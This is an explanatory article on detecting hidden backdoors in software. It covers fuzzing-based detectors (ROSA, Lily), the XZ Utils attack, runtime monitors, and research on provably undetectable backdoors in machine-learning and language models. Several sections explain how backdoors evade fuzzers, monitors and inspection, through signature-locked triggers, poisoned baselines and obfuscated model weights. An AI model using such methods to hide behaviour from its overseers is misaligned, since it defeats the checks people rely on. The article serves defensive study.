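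If the first step is too short, the fuzzer misses some ordinary kinds of input and ROSA later reports them as suspicious, but if it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and ROSA then stores the backdoor's behaviour as normal. The researchers tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes. Longer first steps left fewer inputs to inspect but made more runs fail, though at least 72% of runs succeeded at every length. With a one-minute first step, the fuzzer triggered the backdoor during that step in about one run in 18. ROSA still found the backdoor in those runs, because other inputs that triggered it still looked unusual.

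### Seventeen backdoors in eight hours

No suitable collection of backdoors existed, so the researchers built one called ROSARUM. It contains the three attacks on ProFTPD, vsFTPd and PHP, four backdoors from router software, and ten artificial ones. One artificial backdoor is the sudo example. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the other nine in widely used programs, and ROSA's developers tested the programs without knowing how the backdoors worked. The researchers left out the XZ Utils backdoor because its cryptographic check stops a fuzzer from triggering it in any reasonable time.

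They ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours each time. On the web server in a Belkin router, AFL++ never triggered the backdoor from its standard starting inputs. The researchers added ten runs with starting inputs aimed at web addresses, a convenient place for a secret trigger, and seven triggered the backdoor. In total, ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs (87%), taking an hour and a half on average.

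In all 24 failed runs, AFL++ never generated an input that triggered the backdoor, so ROSA's check on system calls caused none of the failures. The check did this well partly because the backdoors chosen for the test all cause unusual system calls when triggered. Most run commands for the attacker, and others encrypt or delete the user's files.

On average, a person had to inspect about seven inputs per run, at roughly two minutes each. The count for each run is the number of ROSA's reports someone would have to pick at random for a 95% chance of including one that triggers the backdoor. When a run found no such input, the person had to inspect every report.

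A weaker tester could easily recognise some of these backdoors. ROSA's report on ProFTPD shows the server creating a process, giving it full administrator rights and starting a shell, and the suspicious input contains the odd command HELP ACIDBITCHEZ. The tester can see that something is wrong without reading ProFTPD's code. A report that the program reads data on one input but not on another is much harder to judge, and the researchers expect an expert who understands the program to inspect the reports.

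They also compared ROSA with Stringer, a 2017 tool that searches a program for fixed text likely to be part of a trigger. The table shows six of the 17 backdoors.

| Program | Runs in which ROSA found the backdoor | Inputs AFL++ saved | Inputs to inspect with ROSA | Stringer's result | Texts to inspect with Stringer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vsFTPd | 10 of 10 | 1,890 | 4 | missed | 117 |
| ProFTPD | 6 of 10 | 2,995 | 8 | found in 7 seconds | 314 |
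| PHP | 9 of 10 | 11,631 | 8 | found in 6 minutes | 573 |
| sudo | 10 of 10 | 167 | 1 | missed | 137 |
| libsndfile (audio) | 7 of 10 | 10,376 | 12 | found in 5 seconds | 8 |
| SQLite (database) | 10 of 10 | 4,705 | 26 | missed | 226 |

Stringer found only 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to inspect, 44 times as many items as ROSA. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Stringer can't detect most backdoors. Yet ROSA missed each of Stringer's four finds in at least one of its ten runs. Stringer found one of them, in the image library libpng, in four seconds, while ROSA missed it in two runs. A tool that reads the program can find a fixed word in the code even if a fuzzer would need a long time to produce it. Stringer runs so quickly that a tester could reasonably use both.

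### Ten minutes for each new version

ROSA is too slow to check every change to a busy project, and it nearly always reports a few harmless inputs. Many projects automatically test each change and allow about ten minutes for fuzzing. Developers would soon ignore tests that regularly raised false alarms.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a second tool, Lily, which compares a new version of a program with the previous one. Lily first takes the inputs that the fuzzer saved while testing the previous version, runs them on the new version, and records the set of system call types that each one causes. It treats these sets as normal behaviour. Lily then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. When a newly saved input causes a set outside the normal ones, Lily runs that input on the previous version too, and raises an alarm only if the previous version doesn't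 produce the same set.

Suppose an update makes a program write to a log file on every run. Every input then causes different calls in the two versions, but Lily has already recorded the log writing as normal for the new one. Unusual inputs can also cause unusual calls in both versions. For example, both the old and new versions of PHP's server refuse a web request with a stated length of hundreds of terabytes. To measure how much each comparison helps, the researchers tested Lily on harmless changes with only one comparison switched on.

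| What raises an alarm | False alarms on harmless commits | False alarms on harmless releases |
|---|---|---|
| Calls unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Calls that the old version does not make | 10% | 58% |
| Both together | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The tests covered the 13 open-source programs in ROSARUM, with 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases. Releases raise more alarms because each one combines many changes. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of libsndfile, which Lily flagged in every run.

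The researchers then planted the backdoors in one commit of each program and in 50 releases, and ran Lily 20 times on each. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases, and it caught all 63 backdoors at least once. The lowest rates, around 40%, were for releases of ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile. The harness, the code that connects the fuzzer to these programs, was still at an early stage when the older releases came out.

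The fuzzer makes different random choices each time, so repeating a run can catch a backdoor that an earlier run missed. Lily detected the backdoored libsndfile commit in 13 of 20 runs. At that rate, three runs would all miss it about 4% of the time. But repeating runs on harmless changes also produces more false alarms.

To locate the code responsible for an alarm, Lily finds the changed lines that the suspicious input runs and the lines that make the unusual calls. The altered vsFTPd release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily reduced these to seven lines, which open a network connection and start a shell. Some PHP releases differed by about two million lines, and Lily's reports on them averaged 11 lines. For a weaker tester, this reduction may matter as much as the detection rate, because seven lines are few enough to look up one by one.

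Real backdoors are so rare that most alarms will still be false. If one commit in 100,000 contained a backdoor, a project with that many commits would get about 200 false alarms and probably one real one. Developers probably have time to check 200 short reports over several years, but they would have to keep reading them carefully. Some false alarms are easy to recognise, such as those in PHP from commits that merged very large numbers of changes, and one in libpng from a change to the harness.

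An earlier method looks for unusual activity by a project's contributors rather than unusual behaviour by the program. According to figures that Kokkonis and colleagues cite, it caught 15 of 19 attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Most of those attacks were of kinds Lily was not built to handle, so the figures don't show which method is better. The two could be used together, because an attacker who behaves like an ordinary contributor still has to hide what the program does.

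### Changed code that the fuzzer never runs

The 90% figure applies to backdoors that a fuzzer can reach. To find out how much new code a fuzzer reaches, the researchers measured its coverage on 337 code-changing commits in 12 projects. On average, the fuzzer ran only about 32% of the lines it was supposed to check. Depending on the commit, it ran anywhere from very few of those lines to all of them.

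A fuzzer has no chance of triggering a backdoor in a line it never runs, however good the check on system calls is. An attacker who could see which code the fuzzer missed would put the backdoor there rather than in a random place, so the detection rate could be much lower than 32% of 90%.

The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the harnesses. Some parts of a program had no harness that reached them, and others had only early versions. With current harnesses, the fuzzer typically reached nearly all the changed code. A project can therefore close much of the gap by writing the missing harnesses, but this takes knowledge of the program. A weaker tester may have to rely on the code's author to write them, which lets the author decide which code the fuzzer can reach.

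Coverage reports give the tester some protection even when the fuzzer never finds the trigger, because the author of new code that remains untested after long fuzzing may have to explain why. But with average coverage at 32%, one more untested function would not stand out.

### Attackers who know about the check

Vetting tools become less useful once attackers can study them. Kokkonis and colleagues considered five ways an attacker might try to evade Lily, but measured the effect of only some.

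The simplest way to get a backdoor past Lily is to skip the check, since a project's main developers can often switch off automatic tests. The researchers propose that the website hosting the code run Lily itself and warn everyone who uses the project. An attacker can also put the backdoor where fuzzing doesn't reach, so the researchers recommend better harnesses, coverage reports, and longer runs on randomly chosen changes.

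An attacker might also spread a backdoor over several commits. The researchers tested this by repeating the PHP attack, in which the backdoor was inserted, removed and inserted again. Lily caught both insertions in about 80% of runs and raised no alarm at the removal. They describe the removal as part of the attackers' disguise, but it was Popov's real repair, so the test does not show how Lily would handle a backdoor deliberately split into harmless-looking parts. For that, they rely on the argument that the first commit to make the program behave unusually will raise the alarm, if the fuzzer triggers it.

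The fourth approach is to use only system calls that the program already makes. Several backdoors in ROSARUM do this, but Lily still caught them because it checks which types of call occur together in one run. For example, a program may open network connections for some inputs and start other programs for others, but never do both for the same input. The researchers accept that an attacker could in theory match a normal combination every time. They expect this to be difficult in practice but did not ask anyone to try.

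The last approach is to corrupt Lily's record of normal behaviour. Lily reuses inputs from earlier versions and treats the behaviour they trigger as normal. If inputs that trigger a future backdoor are already in the collection when the payload arrives, Lily will treat the payload's calls as normal too. In a simulated extreme case, where an attacker had slipped 100 such inputs into the collection unnoticed, detection fell from 90% to 54% for commits and from 83% to 46% for releases.

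Kokkonis and colleagues describe the remaining protection as a one-in-two chance of blocking the attack, but that is an average, and results varied widely between programs. Lily caught 3 of the 13 backdoored commits in every run and missed 4 in all 20 runs. Repeating the test would probably not help with those four, because the misses come from the record of normal behaviour and not from chance in the fuzzing. By contrast, detection of ProFTPD's backdoor did not fall, because inputs can trigger it in so many ways, with different sets of calls, that 100 planted inputs did not cover them all.

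A hardened version of Lily discards any inherited input that causes different calls in the old and new versions of the program. An input planted in advance triggers the payload only in the new version, so this rule removes it. Detection returned to 90% for commits and 84% for releases. But the rule also discards inputs whose calls changed for legitimate reasons, and false alarms rose to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases, which is probably too many for everyday use. The researchers suggest using the hardened version on a random sample of changes, so that attackers cannot predict which changes it will check.

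These results are encouraging about the one attack simulated in detail, but they are weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because nobody designed the 13 backdoors to evade Lily. The attacks on ProFTPD, vsFTPd and PHP happened years before Lily existed, and the artificial backdoors come from the benchmark for ROSA. An attacker with a copy of Lily could privately revise a backdoor until it raised no alarm, as they could with a fuzzer.

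### Wrong numbers and ordinary system calls

Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor must make system calls, because a program can affect the outside world only through them. This is true of a whole program, but a harmful call may look the same as a harmless one. Suppose a hospital program calculates and prints a dose, and a backdoor multiplies the dose by ten for one particular patient number. The program makes the same system calls to print 50 as to print 5, so neither ROSA nor Lily would report a difference.

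The sudo backdoor shows the limit of this method. The backdoor only changes a return value from "failure" to "success", and ROSA detects it because the rest of sudo then acts on that value and runs a command. If a tester fuzzed only the function that checks passwords, "let_me_in" would cause no unusual calls. A function that approves forged signatures or returns a badly sorted list would not cause any either. A hidden fault in a programming-contest solution also usually has no effect beyond printing a wrong answer.

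Even in the complete program, whether ROSA detects this backdoor depends on which inputs it has stored. If they include a successful login with a real password, that login may well be the closest match for "let_me_in". The program would then run the command and make the same calls for both inputs.

Checks on output and checks on system calls therefore cover different payloads. The table applies to a sorting function whose fault a test has already triggered.

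| What the function does when triggered | Check on the returned list | Check on system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a list with one element missing | catches it | misses it |
| Returns the right list but copies it to a hidden file | misses it | catches it |
| Returns the right list but adds private data to a log it always writes | misses it | misses it |

In the last row, the function writes to its log on every run, so an extra line adds no new type of call. ROSA and Lily record only the types of call, such as "write", and ignore what the program writes and where. Also recording the contents would reveal the extra line, but contents vary between inputs even in programs without backdoors, so false alarms would rise sharply.

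Both tools also learn what is normal from the program under test. If a program sends its user's data to a stranger on every run, ROSA treats this as normal. HumIDIFy, an older tool, avoids this problem by comparing a program with a human-written description of what such programs should do. For instance, a web server may read and write files but should not use certain kinds of network connection. The description doesn't depend on the program's author, but it is too general to reveal a secret password, since checking passwords is normal for a server.

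Lily relies on the old version being clean, so it will not report a backdoor that was already there. Its developers suggest auditing a project once with ROSA and then using Lily for later changes. Someone who receives a new program from a stronger author has no trusted earlier version and can only use ROSA, which is slower. They would then have to judge ROSA's reports without knowing how an honest version behaves.

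## The XZ Utils backdoor: a trigger locked by a cryptographic key

In February 2024 an attacker released a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, free compression software that many Linux systems include. It gave the attacker control of servers through OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to a computer remotely. A fuzzer can produce ":)" by luck and copy "zerodium" out of a comparison, but no fuzzer could have triggered this backdoor, because it ran only commands with a digital signature that the attacker alone could make. A software developer found it less than five weeks after its release, mainly because it made logins half a second slower.

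### From a compression library to the login service

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless changes to the project. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several people, whose email addresses mostly appear nowhere else, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the work. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

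Most of Jia Tan's work was sound. Collin later reviewed the changes one by one for Tukaani, the project's website, and approved nearly all of them, apart from some ordinary mistakes. Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping only eight changes, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024).

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises services. The systemd library they add for this loads liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils, so code in liblzma ran inside the OpenSSH login server even though OpenSSH does not itself use XZ Utils.

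The attacker disguised the compiled backdoor as two input files for testing the decompressor. As *The xz attack shell script* points out, an ordinary file of compiled code would have looked suspicious. But the test directory already held many odd files, and a note there described many of them as handmade. The build instruction that unpacked the backdoor appeared only in the release archives, never in the public repository where reviewers read the code.

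### Half a second per login

Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test version of Debian used a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that detects memory misuse, also reported errors in liblzma. He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

The delay occurred because the backdoor searched the computer's memory for functions to replace whenever the login server started, whether or not the attacker was connecting. The chance of triggering the payload was practically zero, but the slowdown appeared on every normal login. Even printing the server's help text took about 0.5 seconds instead of 0.01 on one of Freund's computers. A differential test comparing the speed of the old and new versions could have exposed the change in one run.

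The test would have had to start the server in the usual way, though. The backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and Freund saw no slowdown when he first started the server by hand. He located the cause by recording the program's path with the backdoor active and inactive and looking for where the two paths diverged.

Valgrind had exposed the problem more than three weeks earlier, on 4 March, when users of Red Hat's distributions began seeing Valgrind errors. Richard W.M. Jones, a Fedora developer, saw them in his own projects, and Fedora's developers reported them to Jia Tan. On 8 March Jia Tan made a change that supposedly fixed the errors. The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce. At about the same time, a genuine bug in related code was causing crashes on another distribution, which may have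 made the Valgrind errors seem less strange.

The check had worked, but the testers asked Jia Tan, the backdoor's author, to explain the failure. A weaker tester is especially likely to do this, since the author knows the code better. One precaution is to test each claimed fix separately. A release built with only the change of 8 March should still have produced the errors, which would have shown that Jia Tan's explanation was wrong.

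A contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) suspected that the attacker had adapted Windows malware and that the poorly adapted parts caused the slowdown. This is a guess, but a signature check does not require half a second of preparation. A more careful attacker might have avoided both the delay and the memory errors.

### A command that only one person can sign

*Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection*, by Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues, describes what the backdoor did during a login. It replaced a function the server uses to check certain digital signatures. The replacement looked for a hidden command signed by the attacker. If it found none, it carried out the normal check, so ordinary logins still worked. If the signature was valid, it ran the command with full control of the machine before the login finished.

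Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, while the public key can only check them. The backdoor contained only the public key, so someone who read every byte of the backdoor still could not sign a command.

RSA, a common signature method, shows how this works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 55 and 3. A signature s is valid for the message 7 if s³ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. The owner of the private key, 27, divides 7²⁷ by 55 and uses the remainder, 28, as the signature. Anyone can confirm that 28³ = 21,952 leaves a remainder of 7.

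Calculating the private key requires the factors of 55, which are 5 and 11. A tester could find these immediately, or try all 55 possible signatures. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to factor them on an ordinary computer.

The backdoor also did not contain the attacker's payload, which would have arrived with the signed command. *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that nobody has seen such a command, so nobody knows what the attacker planned to run.

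### Fixed, hashed and signed triggers

Suppose a tester has the source code of a sorting function that returns a wrong list when its input contains a secret value. The way the function checks for that value determines how easily the tester can recover it.

If the function compares the input with a fixed string, a tester can find the string by reading the code or by using a guided fuzzer or a solver.

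The author can instead store a cryptographic hash of the string and compare it with the hash of each input. This stops the fuzzer and the solver, and someone reading the code can see the check but not the string.

A hash protects only secrets that are hard to guess. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can test them all in three and a half minutes. Trying every 64-bit number at that speed would take 585 years, or about seven months with 1,000 such computers. A random 128-bit string has far too many possible values to try them all.

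A signature check removes the risk of a weak secret, since a computer generates the private key. It also protects the backdoor after the first attack. If the trigger is a secret string, anyone who records it can use it again, even if the program stores only its hash. With the XZ backdoor, someone who recorded an attack could not change the command without making the signature invalid.

| Trigger | Running a guided fuzzer | Using a solver | Reading the code |
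|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | finds it | finds it | shows the string |
| Hash of a short string | unlikely to find it | unlikely to find it | shows the hash, so the tester can try every string |
| Hash of a long random string | fails | fails | shows the check but not the string |
| Signature | fails | fails | shows the check but not how to sign |

Tests are therefore about as unlikely to produce a long random trigger string as a valid signature. Some proofs that testing cannot find a backdoor also rely on signatures being easy to check but hard to make without the private key.

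However, a tester who finds the check doesn't need an input that passes it. They can edit a copy of the program so that the check always succeeds, then run it. The sorting function would return a wrong list at once. Nobody reading the XZ Utils repository could have done this, because the check was in compiled code inside a supposed test file.

### A fuzzing build without the startup feature

Kokkonis and colleagues left this backdoor out of ROSA's benchmark because a fuzzer would have to forge a signature to trigger it. Every run would have failed before ROSA had any unusual system calls to examine, so the test would have measured only the strength of the cryptography. They suggest that a tool that inspects the code might flag such obstacles as suspicious.

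XZ Utils was already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. In March 2023 Jia Tan replaced Collin as the project's main contact there, with Collin's approval, and so would receive its bug reports. In June a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied changes that used indirect functions, which let a library choose between versions of a function as a program starts, such as a faster version for newer processors. The backdoor later used this feature to run its own code at startup.

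In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off indirect functions when it built XZ Utils, saying they did not work with one of its memory-checking tools. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the request passed easily because an automatic check confirmed that Jia Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions and marked the request as ready to merge. OSS-Fuzz then quickly approved it. A Google engineer later explained that each project's developers decide which parts of their code OSS-Fuzz tests.

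According to the timeline, the change may well have been innocent on its own. Someone on the Openwall (2024) list suspected that it also kept the backdoor out of the fuzzing builds, since the backdoor installed itself only when indirect functions were enabled. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that another motive may have been to avoid coverage reports that might have drawn attention to new code the fuzzer could not reach.

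The change probably made little difference to whether fuzzing could find the backdoor. OSS-Fuzz normally builds projects from their repositories, and the instruction that installed the backdoor was only in the release archives. The instruction also worked only when certain Linux packages were being built. In addition, a fuzzer that tests decompression never attempts a login.

By the time the backdoor appeared, its author received the fuzzer's reports and could choose which features the fuzzer tested. That arrangement is still a poor one for a weaker tester, who can avoid it by receiving the reports directly and asking someone other than the author to approve any reduction in testing.

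### Checking a rule while the program runs

Brechelmacher and colleagues propose a monitor that watches the program in normal use and raises an alarm when the program breaks a security rule. It doesn't matter how rare the trigger is, because the attacker supplies it while the monitor is running.

Their first rule for OpenSSH was that the server may open a user's session only after that user has completed authentication. For each server process p, they write this in a form equivalent to:

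always: session(p) ⇒ once(authenticated(p))

Here "once" means at some earlier time. The rule misses the XZ backdoor, which runs the attacker's command during authentication and so never opens a session.

Extending the rule to cover running commands fixes this. But the rule still relies on OpenSSH's own report that authentication succeeded, and a different backdoor could falsify that report. The researchers therefore wrote a stricter rule, under which the server may start a new process only after one of the libraries that check passwords and RSA signatures reports a successful check.

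They tested this process rule on a record of three connections to a server with the backdoor. One user logged in with a password and another with an RSA key, and the monitor accepted both. In the other connection, the researchers used the backdoor, and the monitor raised an alarm when the server called the function that runs commands.

The process rule then raised a false alarm when a user logged in with an Ed25519 key, another common kind, because the researchers had left this method out of the rule. They found the mistake by monitoring connections with both the session rule and the process rule and inspecting any connection for which the two gave different results.

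| Connection | Session rule | Process rule |
|---|---|---|
| Password login | accepts | accepts |
| RSA key login | accepts | accepts |
| Command sent through the backdoor | accepts | alarm |
| Ed25519 key login | accepts | false alarm |

This works like a differential test of two rules instead of two programs. Nobody has to know in advance whether a connection is an attack, but someone has to judge each case where the rules disagree. The researchers also suggest keeping the judged records and running every new version of a rule on them, to catch any fix that brings back an old mistake.

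A rule can also rely on a component that contains the backdoor. In another example, the researchers added a secret password to the Linux library that checks passwords. The library reported success for that password, so a rule that relied on its report missed the backdoor. A better rule compared the entered password with the stored record for that user. The process rule has a similar gap. It caught the XZ backdoor because the replaced function ran the command before returning, but it would have missed the backdoor if the function had first reported success and started the command afterwards.

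The main drawback of monitoring is that it raises an alarm only during an attack. A monitor that only reports problems may do so after the command has started running, and a command with full control of the machine could switch the monitor off. A monitor that blocks the command would prevent the damage, but with the process rule it would also have blocked every user with an Ed25519 key. An attacker might also leave a backdoor unused for years, so a lack of alarms can't help someone decide whether to accept a program. A single alarm could still warn everyone else who runs it.

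When a program only calculates a result, the tester can often block the damage more easily. Before using a sorted list, they can check that it is in order and has the same elements as the input. If the check fails, they can sort the input again with a slow, simple routine. This keeps a wrong list from being used even if the backdoor's trigger requires a signature. The check adds time to every run. It fully protects against wrong results only when the properties it tests allow one possible answer, and it doesn't stop the function from secretly copying the list elsewhere.

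### Signs that a short program would not give

Besides the slow logins and memory errors, several other signs were visible without the trigger. For example, one build file in the release archive contained a line that was not in the official version of that file, and comparing the two would have revealed the extra line. But release archives routinely contain build files that the repository does not, and few people compared them with the official versions. After the discovery, Arch Linux switched to building XZ Utils from the repository.

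The test files were a weaker sign. Freund noted that no test in the first backdoored release used them, but Collin wrote in his review that the project's test script tries to decompress every file in the directory, so a new file there needs no test of its own.

Another change put a stray full stop in a build file, so the build wrongly detected Landlock, a Linux security feature, as unavailable. The full stop looks like a typing error, but a test that Landlock was enabled in the finished program would have failed every time. The use of indirect functions was harder to judge. A contributor to a Fedora mailing list called it suspicious in hindsight, but normal for software that needs to run fast on different processors (Fedora, 2024).

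Most of these signs appeared because it is difficult to attack one program from inside another. The backdoor had to get into the build, find OpenSSH's functions in memory and replace them while the server was starting. A short program that only returns its own wrong answer needs none of this. For example, a sorting function can compare the first element of its input with a secret number without any strange files or build scripts, and the comparison takes too little time for anyone to notice.

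A strong lock is harder to hide in a short program, however. A trigger that checks for a fixed number needs only one comparison, but a tester with the source can find the number by fuzzing. To prevent that, the attacker needs a cryptographic hash or a signature check, which takes dozens of lines of code or a call to a cryptographic library. A sorting function, for example, has no ordinary reason to contain either. Even a weaker tester who cannot follow the calculation can ask what it is for, and reject the program if a version without it passes all the same tests.

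The author can choose a task that already calls for cryptographic hashes, such as checking passwords or downloads, where one more comparison may not stand out. The simple hashes in some programming-contest solutions are less useful, because a few billion random inputs would probably produce any given hash value. The author could also avoid cryptography by using an overflowing counter like FFmpeg's.

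## Backdoors that testing provably cannot find, and defences that do not need the trigger

The XZ Utils backdoor obeyed only commands that its author had signed, so no tester could have triggered it by running the program. A short proof shows that even a much simpler secret hides a backdoor from every test that looks only at outputs. Some backdoors in machine-learning models stay hidden even from people who can inspect the whole model. For certain tasks, though, a tester doesn't need to find the trigger, because they can get correct answers from a program that still contains a backdoor, or check each answer before using it.

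### A limit on every test that sees only outputs

Suppose a program has N possible inputs and its author picks one of them at random as the trigger. On every other input, the program gives the same output as a clean version. A tester who runs the program q times and sees only its outputs will hit the trigger with probability at most q/N, however they choose the inputs.

The proof starts with the tester running the clean version. The tester may choose each input based on earlier outputs, and may also flip coins. Once the results of the coin flips are fixed, the tester works through a fixed list of at most q inputs. On the backdoored program, the tester sees the same outputs until they hit the trigger, so they follow the same list in the same order and can hit the trigger only if it is on that list. The list contains at most q of the N inputs and doesn't depend on the author's random choice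 of trigger, so the chance of hitting it is at most q/N. This bound holds for every set of coin flips, so it also holds on average.

If one of N possible inputs is the trigger, a tester who draws inputs at random, with repeats allowed, needs about 3N runs for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who never repeats an input needs 0.95N runs, and the proof shows that no strategy can do better.

The bound applies to property, metamorphic and differential tests, and to a language model that analyses the outputs and suggests what to try next. A stronger tester has no advantage in this setting, because until an input triggers the backdoor, any tester learns nothing about the secret except that the inputs tried so far do not trigger it.

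The proof assumes that the secret is random. If an attacker uses a word like "zerodium" instead, there are far fewer likely candidates, and a tester with a good word list could easily beat q/N. The proof also assumes that the tester sees only outputs. Other information, such as the XZ backdoor's slow logins or a guided fuzzer's partial matches, can lead a tester to a backdoor before anyone hits the trigger. If the program stores the secret as a plain number, a tester who can read the code may not need to run it at all.

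### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the whole model

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of weights, numbers set during training that people can't read like code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest trainer could hide in them. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate, but the company can get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, a service it could sell to applicants. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on sample applications, but altered applications are too rare to turn up among them.

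The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest trainer's models from an honest trainer's. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove results for a detector that can only query the model and for one that has its full description.

The trainer can hide a backdoor from query-based testing by adding a signature check to any model. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature, and overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. Without the private key, no efficient tester can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with the model's full description. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who reads the description could still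 see that the model contains a signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

Hiding the backdoor from someone with full access takes a different method, which the researchers apply to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here g₁·x means multiplying the matching entries of the lists g₁ and x, then adding the results. An honest trainer draws every entry of g₁, g₂ and so on at random from a bell curve and trains only the w's.

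The dishonest trainer first picks a secret list k, then draws the g's so that each product g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if the value inside a term's brackets is 0.1, its cosine is 0.81. Adding 7.5 changes the value to 7.6 and the cosine to −0.81. The total therefore changes sign too, which reverses the model's decision.

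Without k, the g's look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Distinguishing them from such draws would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as the problems about lattices (grids of points) that underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard but have not proved it. A similar construction for another type of network depends on a different unproven assumption.

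The trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the prescribed algorithm on the bank's own data. A proof that the trainer ran the right program would therefore not rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that no single party controls the result.

### What later work changed

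*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the full-access result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and extends the approach to already-trained classifiers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an attempt to build the cosine version, parts of which were harder in practice than the theory suggests.

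The secret k also gives its holder only a limited advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without k can efficiently find small changes to an input that fool the model even more effectively than adding k does. Anyone who sees one input before and after k is added can subtract to get k.

Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the trainer an advantage. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The trainer plants a secret z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every x, even though the two inputs are very different. Someone who knows z could use it to make a model overlook an input it should flag.

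Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish these models from honest ones, because honest models also contain pairs of inputs that nearly collide. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find such a pair efficiently, but the dishonest trainer knows one from the start. An exhaustive search would find these pairs in both kinds of model, so finding one would not prove it was planted.

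An attacker who can only tamper with training data is much weaker. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, training won't install it. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the secret rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance level when it was a random key designed to be hard to learn.

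This helps only a defender who already has representative examples of the trigger, and a tester usually has none. Kaneko suggests getting examples from investigations of past attacks or from people paid to attack the model.

### A game where the defender sees the trigger

Finding a trigger among all possible inputs may be hopeless, but recognising one when it arrives could be easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

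1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers yes or no, from an agreed class of functions. They also choose how likely each input is.
2. A random draw from those inputs decides the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger but differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which. Each case is equally likely.

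The defender gets a full description of the function and can win if the class of functions is simple enough. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and every function in the class says yes to numbers above some cut-off. The original cut-off is 500. If ε is 1%, the attacker can change at most ten answers, so the new cut-off must be between 490 and 510. Only 20 of the 1,000 numbers, or 2%, can therefore serve as triggers.

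For a general class, the result depends on its VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible combination of answers is given by some function in the class. Cut-off functions have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. The defender therefore nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

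The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from small random samples. If the attacker can alter at most a fraction ε of the answers, and ε is one in a million, then a sample of 200,000 random inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered answer. The defender runs the suspect function on such a sample, uses the results to predict the answer on the input they received, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. Making altered answers rarer helps the attacker get past ordinary tests, but it also makes the defender's samples less likely to contain one.

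This strategy can take far too long to run. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists too. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which can do almost any practical yes-or-no calculation on fixed-length inputs, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that always behave the same. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random and reverses one of them. The defender can't predict what that answer should have been, and the scrambling hides the change in the code.

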